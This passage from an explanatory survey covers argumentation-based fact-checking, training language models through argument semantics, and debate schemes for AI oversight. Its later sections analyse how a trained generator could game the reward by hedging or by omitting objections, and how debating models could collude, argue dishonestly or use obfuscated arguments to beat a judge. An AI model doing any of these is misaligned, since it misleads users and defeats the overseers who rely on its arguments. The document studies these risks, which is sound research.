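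This makes errors easier to find and correct, which matters in medicine or law, where someone is accountable for the decision. But the guarantee also holds for a user who is mistaken or has an interest in the outcome, because the formula responds to any change in the same way. Users also can't see why the model gave an argument a particular score, such as 0.9.

*ArgLLM-App* (2026) is an interactive version. It is still an open question whether people who use such tools correct more errors than they introduce. The 2024 ArgLLM paper and MArgE both leave studies with human users to future work.

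Qlt-Arg has only part of this advantage. Its graph shows which passages the semantics accepted and why, but a language model then makes the final decision and may ignore those passages. A user who corrects a credibility score can therefore be sure how the grounded extension will change, but not how the verdict will. ArgRAG and Qnt-Arg calculate their verdicts directly from the graph, but they were less accurate than filtered Qlt-Arg in all six factual settings, except that Qnt-Arg tied with it on DeepFact-Bench with ten passages.

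## Training a language model through a bipolar semantics

The fact-checking systems described so far use language models without further training. *Inference-time argumentation*, which Freedman and colleagues introduced in May 2026, trains the models that write and score the arguments.

### From claim to verdict

The system has two trainable parts. A *generator* reads a claim and writes as many short arguments for and against it as it considers valid, and may leave one side empty. A *scorer* then gives each argument a base score. The claim's base score is always 0.5. DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength, v. The system labels the claim false if v is at most 1/3, true if v is at least 2/3, and uncertain in between.

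Every argument supports or attacks the claim directly, and none supports or attacks another argument. For such a graph, DF-QuAD reduces to v = (1 + S − A)/2, where S is the combined support and A the combined attack. The verdict is therefore "true" if S exceeds A by at least 1/3, and "false" if A exceeds S by at least 1/3.

Suppose the claim is that the train leaves at 9:10. The generator writes two supporting arguments, that the wall timetable gives this time (scored 0.8) and that a passenger caught the train at this time last week (0.5). It writes one attacking argument, that the train leaves at 9:25 because the railway's app lists that time (0.6). Then S = 0.9, A = 0.6 and v = 0.65, so the verdict is "uncertain".

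Limiting the graph to one layer removes much of what makes a semantics argumentative. Nothing can attack a false objection, so full rebuttal fails for every false argument and no argument can be reinstated. The scorer therefore has to give bad objections low scores.

### Training the scorer

The scorer is Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, with an extra network on top that outputs a numerical score. The scorer takes as input the claim, one argument and which side the argument is on. Training begins with a priming phase, in which the extra network learns to reproduce the scores Qwen3-8B gives when prompted.

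The main phase uses labelled claims. Each label sets a target for the claim's strength, v: 1 for true, 0.5 for uncertain and 0 for false. The loss is (v − target)². Because DF-QuAD is differentiable, the training program can backpropagate this loss to each base score.

In the train example, a small increase in the timetable argument's score raises v by 0.25 times as much. The factor is 0.1 for the passenger's argument and −0.5 for the app's. If the label is "false", the loss is 0.65², or about 0.42. Training then pushes both supporting scores down and, most strongly, the attacking score up.

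The direction of each push depends only on the argument's side and the error in v, not on the argument's content. If the train leaves at 9:40, the label "false" is correct and the app's time of 9:25 is wrong, but training still raises the app argument's score.

DF-QuAD's products can also weaken the correction. If five supporting arguments each score 0.7, a small change in one of them changes v by only about 0.004 times as much (0.5 × 0.3⁴). Partly for this reason, *Deep Arguing* (Gould and Toni, 2026) avoids large products and uses a semantics that adds up weighted strengths. Its system classifies images and tables by treating labelled examples as arguments. It improves on the system in Gould and Toni's *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Case-Based Reasoning* (2025), which also learned the strengths of given arguments by gradient.

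Freedman and colleagues add two optional losses. One is the penalty for scoring paraphrases differently. The other uses sets of four arguments that GPT-5 wrote in descending order of quality, and penalises the scorer when an argument fails to outscore any weaker one by at least 0.1. The researchers kept a set only if Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced its order twice.

### Rewarding the generator

The generator produces text, so the program cannot pass a gradient back to it through the scores. It learns by reinforcement instead. For each training claim, it writes two complete sets of arguments. A scorer that no longer changes rates them, and DF-QuAD computes v for each set. The reward then depends on v, the label and the thresholds α = 1/3 and β = 2/3:

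- True claim: 100 if v ≥ β, and 200v/β − 100 otherwise.
- False claim: 100 if v ≤ α, and 200(1 − v)/(1 − α) − 100 otherwise.
- Uncertain claim: 100 if α ≤ v ≤ β, 100 − 200(α − v)/α if v < α, and 100 − 200(v − β)/(1 − β) if v > β.

Output that the program cannot parse into arguments receives a reward of −1,000. The table shows the rewards for several strengths, along with the average reward over equal numbers of true, false and uncertain claims.

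| Strength v | Verdict | True claim | False claim | Uncertain claim | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | −100 | 100 | −100 | −33.3 |
| 0.2 | false | −40 | 100 | 20 | 26.7 |
| 0.5 | uncertain | 50 | 50 | 100 | 66.7 |
| 0.65 | uncertain | 95 | 5 | 100 | 66.7 |
| 0.8 | true | 100 | −40 | 20 | 26.7 |
| 1 | true | 100 | −100 | −100 | −33.3 |

If the 9:10 claim is false, the example's arguments receive a reward of 5. Suppose the generator's other attempt includes one more objection, scored 0.5. Then A rises to 0.8, v falls to 0.55 and the reward is 35. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares the two attempts and makes the one with the higher reward more likely.

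A system that returned 0.5 for every claim would receive an average reward of 66.7 out of 100 but label only a third of the claims correctly. Any other constant strength between the thresholds would receive the same average. A high average reward is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. The average can also rise just because the generator makes fewer formatting errors, since one unparseable output in a hundred lowers such a system's average by about 11 points.

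Training can end in this kind of hedging. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, graded against the answer key, four of six runs ended with the model answering "I don't know" to every question. Freedman and colleagues' scheme rewards hedging more, because a strength of 0.5 on a true or false claim earns a reward three quarters of the way from the lowest to the highest. However, GRPO compares attempts at the same claim, and on true and false claims a strength slightly to the correct side of 0.5 earns more than 0.5 itself. A generator with some knowledge can therefore do better than hedge. Freedman and colleagues do not break their results down by verdict, so they do not show how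 much hedging occurred.

Two attempts per claim also give a coarse training signal. Standard GRPO divides the difference in reward by the spread within the group, so with two attempts a win by 5 points counts as much as a win by 100. If both attempts earn 100, the generator learns nothing from that claim.

### Results

The training set has 1,000 claims, divided almost equally among the labels true, false and uncertain. The main test set has 750 claims with the same balance. The other test set has 1,746 AVeriTeC claims, of which 68 percent are false. Because of this imbalance, Freedman and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the three labels. Guessing would score about 0.333 on either test. No system here has access to web evidence, so the AVeriTeC figures are not comparable with those in Han and colleagues' experiments.

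The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. All the systems use Qwen3-8B.

| System | Three-way test | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|
| *No arguments* | | |
| Asked directly | 0.635 (0.599–0.668) | 0.454 (0.427–0.483) |
| Fine-tuned on the labels | 0.659 (0.624–0.692) | 0.446 (0.421–0.472) |
| Reinforcement on the labels | 0.592 (0.556–0.625) | 0.485 (0.461–0.511) |
| *Arguments, no training* | | |
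| Every argument scores 0.5 | 0.555 (0.519–0.591) | 0.405 (0.382–0.427) |
| Prompted scores | 0.585 (0.549–0.620) | 0.406 (0.381–0.430) |
| *Trained generator* | | |
| Prompted scores | 0.591 (0.555–0.625) | 0.426 (0.401–0.451) |
| *Trained scorer* | | |
| Trained on Qwen's arguments | 0.588 (0.552–0.623) | 0.415 (0.388–0.442) |
| The same, with optional losses | 0.590 (0.553–0.626) | 0.471 (0.442–0.501) |
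| Trained on GPT-5's arguments | 0.677 (0.643–0.712) | 0.460 (0.431–0.488) |
| The same, with optional losses | 0.584 (0.548–0.619) | 0.466 (0.438–0.495) |

The trained scorer that did best on the three-way test was trained on GPT-5's arguments without the optional losses. It also did best on the validation claims, so Freedman and colleagues would have chosen it before seeing the test results. It labels about 69 more of the 750 claims correctly than prompted scores do, and the intervals for the two do not overlap on either test. It labels only about 14 more correctly than direct fine-tuning does, and those intervals overlap widely. A different trained scorer has the best AVeriTeC result of the group, 0.471, but it barely improves on prompted scores in the three-way test, and direct reinforcement achieves 0.485 on AVeriTeC.

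Training the generator improved accuracy only slightly. With prompted scores, accuracy rose from 0.585 to 0.591 on the three-way test, a difference of four or five claims, and from 0.406 to 0.426 on AVeriTeC. Training the generator took 19 hours on three A100 GPUs, whereas training a scorer without the optional losses took about 15 minutes. Combining the trained generator with the best scorer gave accuracies of 0.668 and 0.458, slightly lower than with the same scorer and the untrained generator. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the scorer may have been a poor match for the trained generator's arguments.

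Yue and Vance offer another possible explanation for the small gain. In their 814 training runs, the grader's knowledge corrected only about one answer in a hundred on new questions, because a reward can only select among answers the model already gives. A generator may likewise learn to choose among the arguments it already writes without learning new facts.

The confidence intervals account for the choice of test claims but not for variation between training runs. The results are also sensitive to small changes in the method. Changing the thresholds to 0.4 and 0.6 raised one combined system's score on AVeriTeC from 0.468 to 0.485, level with direct reinforcement, but lowered its score on the three-way test from 0.581 to 0.538.

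A replication with Gemma-4-E4B, a small model from Google, found smaller gains. On the three-way test, the best trained scorer reached 0.517, compared with 0.492 for prompted scores. On AVeriTeC, it reached 0.404, compared with 0.370 for constant scores. Asking Gemma directly gave 0.524 and 0.444, so arguing did not beat the direct answer on either test. GPT-5's arguments also no longer had an advantage. A scorer trained on them without the optional losses reached 0.491 on the three-way test, while one trained on Gemma's own arguments reached 0.517.

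### Where the truth signal comes from

Freedman and colleagues conclude that a formal semantics can be "a useful training signal" for scoring arguments. Their best evidence is a comparison with scorers trained only in the priming phase. For the scorer that learned from GPT-5's arguments, adding the loss through DF-QuAD raised accuracy from 0.588 to 0.677 on the three-way test and from 0.410 to 0.460 on AVeriTeC. For the scorer that learned from Qwen's arguments, the gains were under one percentage point.

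This shows that training through the semantics can work. But the loss also introduces the labels, which the priming phase does not use, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the semantics from the effect of the labels. The labels supply the information about truth, and DF-QuAD turns it into a correction for each score, whether or not the labels are right. If somebody swapped "true" and "false" throughout the training set, the same loss would teach the scorer to favour objections to true claims.

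Retraining with QE fits this reading. Freedman and colleagues trained all four scorers again with QE in place of DF-QuAD.

| Scorer | Three-way test, QE | Three-way test, DF-QuAD | AVeriTeC, QE | AVeriTeC, DF-QuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's arguments | 0.681 | 0.677 | 0.445 | 0.460 |
| The same, with optional losses | 0.680 | 0.584 | 0.458 | 0.466 |
| Qwen's arguments | 0.568 | 0.588 | 0.464 | 0.415 |
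| The same, with optional losses | 0.611 | 0.590 | 0.445 | 0.471 |

QE does better in three of the four comparisons on the three-way test, and DF-QuAD does better in three of the four on AVeriTeC, where both average 0.453. The two rules can give opposite verdicts on fixed scores, but a trained scorer can adapt its scores to either rule. A more informative experiment would replace the semantics with a cruder rule, such as the average supporting score minus the average attacking score. If that worked equally well, the choice of semantics would matter very little.

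The language model had some information about truth from the start. When every argument scores 0.5, the verdict depends only on how many arguments the generator writes on each side. A claim is judged true if it has supporters and no attackers, or one attacker and at least three supporters. If both sides have two or more arguments, the verdict is always "uncertain". This rule ignores the quality of the arguments but still gets 55.5 percent of the three-way test right, presumably because Qwen writes fewer objections to claims it would label true.

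Scorers may also benefit from differences in where the claims come from. In both the training set and the three-way test, the uncertain claims come from different datasets than the true and false ones. The test's uncertain claims are debating topics, such as whether robotics in manufacturing improves product quality, while the others come from a set of trivia-style questions. A scorer could therefore do fairly well by recognising debatable topics. AVeriTeC offers a check because all its claims come from one source. On that dataset, the best scorer's lead over prompted scores falls from 9.2 points to 5.4.

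Yue and Vance show that a model readily learns rules about kinds of question during training. In one experiment, a judge model rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. After training, the model refused to name 98 percent of the other such capitals it had known. If the labels were systematically wrong about one kind of claim, a scorer might generalise the error in the same way.

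### What the trained scores mean

Training uses one label to correct several base scores at once, and many combinations of scores produce the same verdict. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe a similar problem, which they call a *reasoning shortcut*, in systems that pass a neural network's output through fixed logical rules. Suppose a driving system must stop for pedestrians and red lights. If it mistakes pedestrians for red lights, it still stops, so labels that record only whether to stop cannot reveal the mistake. The mistake causes trouble when the rules change, for example when an emergency vehicle may pass a red light but not a pedestrian.

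Base scores have no agreed correct values, but Freedman and colleagues tested whether stronger arguments score higher. They used new sets of four arguments that GPT-5 had written in order of quality. A rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement with that order.

| Scores | Rank correlation | Variance between paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 0.878 | 0.013 |
| Trained on Qwen's arguments | 0.525 | 0.007 |
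| The same, with optional losses | 0.944 | 0.005 |
| Trained on GPT-5's arguments | 0.709 | 0.008 |
| The same, with optional losses | 0.921 | 0.006 |

The scorer with the most accurate verdicts on the three-way test thus ranked arguments worse than the untrained model did. Adding the optional losses fixed its ranking but reduced its accuracy on that test from 0.677 to 0.584. Freedman and colleagues suggest that noise in the synthetic rankings may explain part of the decline, and the scorer trained with the optional losses had an advantage because it had seen rankings made in the same way. Even so, better verdicts clearly did not require better judgements of individual arguments.

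One possible reason is that the scorer is given the claim. It could classify the claim as true or false without using the arguments, then give high scores to every argument on the matching side. The verdict would then be as accurate as that classification, regardless of the arguments. This would lower both the rank correlation and the variance between paraphrases, as happened here. It cannot be the whole explanation, because a scorer that ignored the arguments entirely would have a rank correlation of about zero. Replacing the arguments with irrelevant text and checking whether the verdicts change would test how much the scorer relies on the claim alone.

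That test matters because the system's main attraction is that its explanations are faithful. Freedman and colleagues contrast it with ordinary reasoning models, citing *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026). Yu and colleagues rewarded a small model for correct final answers on 40 tasks, and on 19 of them the written reasoning came to have less influence on the answer. In inference-time argumentation, as in ArgLLMs, the verdict follows from the scores, but nothing guarantees that the scores follow from the arguments' content.

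### Reward shaping before language models

Researchers combined argumentation with reinforcement learning before language models could write the arguments. *Reward shaping* gives a learner extra rewards that guide it towards good behaviour. The survey *Argumentation and Machine Learning* (2024) describes a 2012 system that used arguments to shape rewards in simulated football. Gao and Toni (2014) extended the approach to teams of agents in *Argumentation Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*.

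In their game, players try to win the ball from opponents who have possession. Experts supply rules of thumb, for example that the player closest to the ball should tackle. Each rule that applies becomes an argument for an action. Two arguments attack each other if they recommend different actions to one player or the same action to two players. A ranking of the goals behind the rules removes some of these attacks. Actions that the grounded extension supports then receive a bonus.

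Teams trained with the bonus won the ball faster than teams trained without it. They also beat a fixed strategy that followed the same recommendations, which suggests that learning corrected some of the experts' mistakes. Such correction was possible because the players still received the game's own reward, which measured how quickly they won the ball.

*Argumentative Reward Learning* (Ward, Belardinelli and Toni, 2022) used preferred semantics to get more comparisons from a small amount of human feedback. The arguments were 100 random paths through a maze, and two paths attacked each other if they were far enough apart at any point. The preferred extensions were therefore groups of similar paths. A person compared pairs of paths, and the program applied these preferences to whole groups, turning 100 comparisons into 4,115.

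A reward model trained on the extended set predicted preferences correctly 84.7 percent of the time, up from 79.8 percent. With 200 human comparisons, the extension barely changed this accuracy (89.3 against 89.6 percent), but the agent trained with it still navigated the maze better. When Ward and colleagues alternated between collecting preferences and training the agent, extending the preferences made performance worse.

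Both systems used an outside standard, the game's result in one and human preferences in the other. The semantics resolved conflicts in advice or extended judgements to similar cases, so neither experiment tested it as the only standard.

### Whether the generator might weaken one side

Because one model writes both sides, it can reach the rewarded verdict by weakening the losing side's case. Suppose a true claim has two supporters, scored 0.6 and 0.5, and two attackers, scored 0.5 and 0.4. Then S = 0.8, A = 0.7 and v = 0.55, and the model earns a reward of 65. The table shows how two changes would affect this result.

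| Change | S | A | v | Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the best supporter to 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.65 | uncertain | 95 |
| Leave out the attacker scored 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | true | 100 |

Omitting an objection earns the full reward, but adding even a perfect supporting argument does not. In general, a claim can come out true only if the combined attack is at most 2/3, and two objections scored 0.5 exceed that. The reward therefore favours fewer or weaker objections when the generator expects a claim to be true. Omitting bad objections does little harm, but omitting good ones hides them from the user even if the claim is true. If the generator wrongly expects a claim to be true, the user misses the objections that would have exposed the error.

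This is an inference from the reward function, and Freedman and colleagues did not test for it. They propose asking people whether they prefer the arguments written before or after training, which might reveal the problem. A more direct check would compare the number and quality of arguments on the losing side before and after training, using a scorer that had no part in training.

The closest experimental evidence comes from systems in which a generator selects part of a text and a predictor classifies the text from that part alone. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes how the two can develop a code. In beer reviews, the generator could select some colour words for positive reviews and others for negative ones, regardless of what the colours indicate about the beer. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, show that a predictor can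 learn meaningless patterns even from random selections. Their predictor reached about 95 percent accuracy on its training reviews from a randomly chosen tenth of each text. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58 percent on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little information about the reviewer's opinion.

Inference-time argumentation is less exposed to this problem because the scorer stays fixed while the generator learns, so the two cannot develop a code together. The generator can still learn which wordings the scorer underrates and use them for the side it predicts will lose. The small change in accuracy suggests that training did not alter the verdicts much, but it is little evidence about the arguments, which could become more one-sided without changing the verdicts. The system also has no opponent that benefits from restoring a missing objection.

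## Rewarding arguers for winning

If each side has its own arguer, each arguer gains by raising objections that the other leaves out. In the simplest scheme of this kind, a semantics alone determines the winner, without any labels. Researchers analysed such schemes long before language models could write arguments, using *mechanism design*, the branch of game theory concerned with finding rules under which self-interested people produce a good collective result.

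### When it pays to disclose everything

In Rahwan and Larson's *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (2008), each participant has a private set of arguments. All participants submit arguments at the same time, and a program computes the grounded extension of the combined graph. The procedure is *strategy-proof* if submitting all their arguments is a best strategy for each participant, whatever the others submit.

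Rahwan and Larson assumed that participants want as many of their own arguments accepted as possible. *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics* (Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, 2009) made this more realistic by giving each participant one *focal argument*, so that a participant wins if the grounded extension contains it.

Let Aᵢ be the arguments of participant i, fᵢ the focal argument, X the arguments that the others submit, and G(Y) the grounded extension of the graph containing the arguments in Y. The theorem is that the procedure is strategy-proof exactly when the following holds for every participant i, every part S of Aᵢ and every possible X:

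If fᵢ is not in G(Aᵢ ∪ X), then fᵢ is not in G((Aᵢ \ S) ∪ X).

In other words, withholding arguments must never turn a loss into a win. This nearly restates the definition, so the 2009 paper adds a condition that is easier to check. One argument *indirectly attacks* another if a path with an odd number of arrows leads from the first to the second. The procedure is strategy-proof if no participant has an argument that indirectly attacks their own focal argument.

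The paper's example of an arguer gaining by hiding an argument is a chain of four arguments, which can be applied to the station platform. Nina wants the others to accept that the train leaves at 9:10, as the wall timetable shows (A). Pia knows that the timetable is out of date (B). Omar thinks he saw a clerk change it this morning (C), but Nina got a closer look and knows that the person was a cleaner (R). The attacks are R → C → B → A.

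| Nina submits | Grounded extension | Result for Nina |
|---|---|---|
| A and R | {B, R} | loses |
| A only | {A, C} | wins |

R is three arrows away from A, so it indirectly attacks Nina's own claim. The rebuttal is now missing because a participant withholds it on purpose.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose Nina had another argument against B that nobody could answer. The grounded extension would then contain A whether or not she mentioned the cleaner, so she would have no reason to hide R. This variant, also from the 2009 paper, contradicts Rahwan and Larson's 2008 claim that when participants want as many arguments accepted as possible, the procedure is strategy-proof only if nobody's arguments indirectly attack one another. Full disclosure gets all three of Nina's arguments accepted, the best she could do, even though R still indirectly attacks A.

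Both results assume that participants cannot invent arguments. Rahwan and Larson imagine an outside verifier who expels anyone caught doing so, as a court punishes perjury. When Rahwan and colleagues drop this assumption, they need a second condition, that no argument outside a participant's own set indirectly defends that participant's focal argument. An argument indirectly defends another if a path with an even number of arrows leads from the first to the second. The platform example doesn't meet this condition, because the remark about the clerk defends the 9:10 claim, and anybody who wants that claim accepted could say they saw a clerk. A language model can write almost any sentence, so it could nearly always invent an argument that would help it.

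A strategy-proof procedure gives the program all the participants' arguments but no others. If Nina had not seen the cleaner, the grounded extension would still contain two falsehoods, A and C, even if everybody disclosed everything.

Competition can partly replace the conditions on disclosure. Suppose two arguers know exactly the same arguments, cannot invent others, and want opposite verdicts on one claim. Either can complete the combined graph by submitting every argument, whatever the other withholds, so neither can get a better result than the complete graph gives if the opponent plays well. Two copies of one language model come close to this situation, so hiding an argument should gain them little. But they also share the same gaps in knowledge, which competition would not fill.

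### Collusion

Competition helps only if the arguers really compete. *Strategic Argumentation* (Governatori, Maher and Olivieri) describes a class of games in which two players take turns contributing arguments, each trying to have an issue settled the way they prefer. *Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation* (Maher, 2016) examines how hard it is to cheat in such games. Neither player knows the other's arguments, and on each turn a player must leave the verdict in their own favour or lose.

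Maher considers two kinds of cheating. In *espionage*, a player secretly learns the opponent's arguments. In *collusion*, the players agree in advance who will win and then make the game look normal. A semantics is *resistant* to a kind of cheating if working out how to exploit it is computationally harder than choosing an ordinary move. The table gives the difficulty of each task as a complexity class. NP contains problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe is harder, includes questions about whether some choice succeeds against every possible reply. PSPACE, which they believe is harder still, includes questions about who can win a long game.

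| Semantics and the claimant's aim | Claimant's move | Opponent's move | Collusion | Espionage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | NP | NP | Σ₂ᵖ | PSPACE |
| Stable, claim in every extension | Σ₂ᵖ | NP | Σ₂ᵖ | PSPACE |
| Stable, claim in at least one extension | NP | Σ₂ᵖ | Σ₂ᵖ | PSPACE |

Grounded semantics resists both espionage and collusion. Stable semantics resists espionage, but under these two aims collusion is no harder than an ordinary move for one of the players. If the claimant needs more than half of the stable extensions, collusion is again harder than ordinary play. The 2016 paper does not cover preferred semantics.

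In Maher's example, the claimant holds A and D and wants A accepted, while the opponent holds B and C. B attacks A and C, C attacks A and B, and D attacks B. After the claimant plays A, an honest opponent plays C and wins, because the claimant has no answer to it. A colluding opponent plays B instead, and the claimant replies with D and wins. The colluding opponent has to pretend not to hold C, which would defeat A, but anyone who inspected its arguments afterwards would notice. *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* (Maher, 2020) identifies corrupt behaviour that the first model does not detect and strengthens the model to catch it. All the aims in the 2016 paper then resist corruption.

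These results do little to protect a training scheme, because they concern the hardest possible graphs. A computer could try every sequence of moves in a debate with a few dozen arguments of the kind that language models usually write. How the scheme assigns rewards matters more. If one arguer's gain always equals the other's loss, collusion cannot raise their combined reward. But if both can avoid a loss together, for example because stable semantics returns no extension and the scheme then gives each of them zero, an arguer facing defeat would gain from that outcome and the other may have little reason to object.

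### Arguments that the speaker does not believe

An arguer can also win with a claim it knows to be wrong. Sakama (2012), in *Dishonest Arguments in Debate Games*, models debates in which players may do this, and discusses how an opponent might detect it. A later version, Sakama (2013), in *Debate Games in Logic Programming*, gives the example of a trial:

1. The prosecutor says that the suspect is guilty because he had a motive.
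2. The defence says that he is not guilty because there is no evidence.
3. The prosecutor produces an eyewitness.
4. The defence says that the witness is not credible because it was dark.
5. The prosecutor says that it was not dark, because a light was on in the victim's apartment.

The prosecutor knows that the light was broken. Without the fifth statement, the prosecutor has no reply and loses. The defence could expose the lie by mentioning the broken light, but only if the defence knows the light was broken.

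Sakama ranks claims by how far they depart from the speaker's beliefs. A *credible* claim follows from those beliefs. An *incredible* claim follows under some ways of resolving the beliefs but not others. An *incorrect* claim follows under none of them but is consistent with the beliefs, and a *false* claim contradicts them. He recommends that players use the most honest kind of claim that will keep them in the game. A player rewarded only for winning has no reason to prefer an honest claim to a less honest one that works equally well, unless the opponent can detect the difference.

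Two of Sakama's results limit the problem. Dishonest claims arise only when arguments rely on the absence of contrary information, as the claim about the light does. If one player is honest and starts out knowing everything the other knows and more, the honest player wins. The second result is encouraging for debates between a well-informed model and a weaker one, but it does not apply to two copies of the same model, since neither knows more. Honesty here means sincerity, so an honest player can still believe something untrue.

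### Grounded semantics as a game

Turn-taking corresponds more closely to grounded semantics when the arguments form a tree. Suppose the claim is at the root and every other argument attacks only the argument above it. The proponent plays the claim, then the players alternate, each attacking the argument just played. A player who cannot move loses. If the tree is finite, the claim is in the grounded extension exactly when the proponent can force a win.

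To prove this, we show two things about every argument a in the tree:

- If a is in the grounded extension, whoever has just played a can force a win.
- If a is not in the grounded extension, the other player can.

We work upwards from the bottom of the tree. An argument at the bottom has no attackers, so the grounded extension contains it. The other player cannot reply, so whoever played it wins.

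Take an argument a higher up, and suppose both statements hold for all its attackers. If a is in the grounded extension, none of its attackers is, because the extension is conflict-free. The other player has to reply with one of these attackers, so by the second statement the player who chose a can force a win. If a is not in the grounded extension, some member b of the extension attacks it, because the grounded extension of a finite graph without cycles is stable. The other player can reply with b and, by the first statement, force a win. Both statements therefore hold for a and, by repeating this step up the graph, for the root.

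On the platform's chain of four arguments, the proponent plays A, the opponent replies with B, the proponent plays C and the opponent replies with R. The proponent has no reply and loses, and the grounded extension does not contain A. A tree with ten attackers for each argument and six levels below the root has more than a million arguments, but the players use only seven in a game. Those seven are good evidence about the whole tree if both players choose well.

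This simple game could go on forever if the graph has cycles. Caminada's *A Discussion Protocol for Grounded Semantics (proofs)* gives a different game that works on such graphs. Again, the proponent can win the game for an argument exactly when that argument is in the grounded extension, and a single win is enough to show membership.

### Adding a judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems on a similar game. Two agents answer a question and take turns making statements, and a human judge decides who gave the most true, useful information. One agent wins only if the other loses.

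In one of their examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows one line of argument until it reaches a statement the judge can assess, so the judge does not have to compare every feature of Alaska and Bali.

The game on the attack tree ends when a player has no reply, and the last argument stands whether or not it is true. In debate, by contrast, the judge checks the last statement. We can express this in the tree by adding an attack on every final statement that fails the check. The player who made that statement then loses, and the proof above still applies.

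The final check can settle very large questions. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes. Suppose Alice says that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and if the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong. Bob points to a wrong half, Alice divides it again, and after at most seven divisions she is making a false claim about a single number, such as that 91 is prime. The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up to her totals and notice that 91 is 7 × 13.

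Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question, however long the computation takes. For any such problem, there is a fast judging procedure with which optimal play gives the correct answer in a polynomial number of steps. Without debate, a judge who only checks a finished solution can handle just the problems in NP.

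This guarantees truth, which grounded semantics alone does not do. In the prime example, the guarantee depends on three conditions. Arithmetic ensures full rebuttal, because every wrong total contains a wrong part. The judge is right about the single number at the end, and both players are good enough to find the mistake. An everyday dispute may lack all three conditions. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

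"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment in which agents competed to convince an image classifier which handwritten digit a picture showed, by revealing a few of its pixels. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. The agents could choose unhelpful pixels but could not change their values. An attack graph contains no evidence of this kind unless somebody checks the arguments against the world.

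### Flaws that neither side can find

Optimal debaters can find any flaw, but real debaters have limited time. A debater can exploit this with *obfuscated arguments*, which break an easy question into subclaims so difficult that neither side can tell which one is false, even if both know that one is. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, note that the problem appeared naturally in debate experiments that Beth Barnes reported in 2020.

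Their example is again about primes. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes. A standard test quickly shows that x is not prime but does not reveal its factors, which can be extremely hard to find. Alice nevertheless says that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Bob has to choose an interval that does contain one, then a smaller interval within it, and so on. He knows she is wrong, but he can win only by finding a factor.

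If one in ten subclaims is false at each level and Bob guesses, he has a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking a false subclaim in all four rounds. Alice would win nearly every time, and training would reward her for winning.

Full rebuttal holds in the attack graph of all arguments that exist in principle, but it fails in the graph of arguments the players can produce, because the true objection names a particular factor that nobody can state. In a freer debate, Bob could cite the primality test directly, but most subjects have no such shortcut.

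### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the *prover*, answers the question, and Bob, the *estimator*, states how likely each answer is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the main claim is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a joint probability distribution over which subclaims are true, which implies a new probability for the main claim. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses in proportion.
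4. Alice chooses a subclaim, and the players repeat the process on it. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new distribution.

Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. He then gives each subclaim a probability of 0.9 but the main claim, which needs all ten, a probability of 0. To profit, Alice has to find a subclaim for which 0.9 is badly wrong, so she now has to find the flaw instead of Bob. If she picks a subclaim at random, it is probably true, and Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1.

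The new rules make the honest Alice's task harder, because Bob can spread doubt over many true subclaims as well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need two conditions for her to succeed:

- *Provability*: some strategy available to Alice gives the right answer to the question and to every subclaim that can arise.
- *Stability*: if each subclaim's answer is wrong with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with a probability of at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number.

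A smaller ρ means a sturdier argument. Suppose the claim is that most studies find a drug works, and 8 of 12 do. Overturning two of the eight would remove the majority. If we choose those two at random, each of the eight has only a 1/4 chance of being overturned, but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 4. A claim that needs all ten of its subclaims has a ρ of 10, because ten small, separate chances of error can add up.

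The guarantee has two parts. First, if both conditions hold, an honest Alice can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average against any Bob, where d is the depth of the debate. Second, whether or not they hold, for every Alice, honest or dishonest, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to at most her probability of answering correctly, divided by ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small error. A dishonest Alice therefore gains almost nothing from obfuscation. Alice also loses if a true claim has only unstable arguments, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept as the safer mistake.

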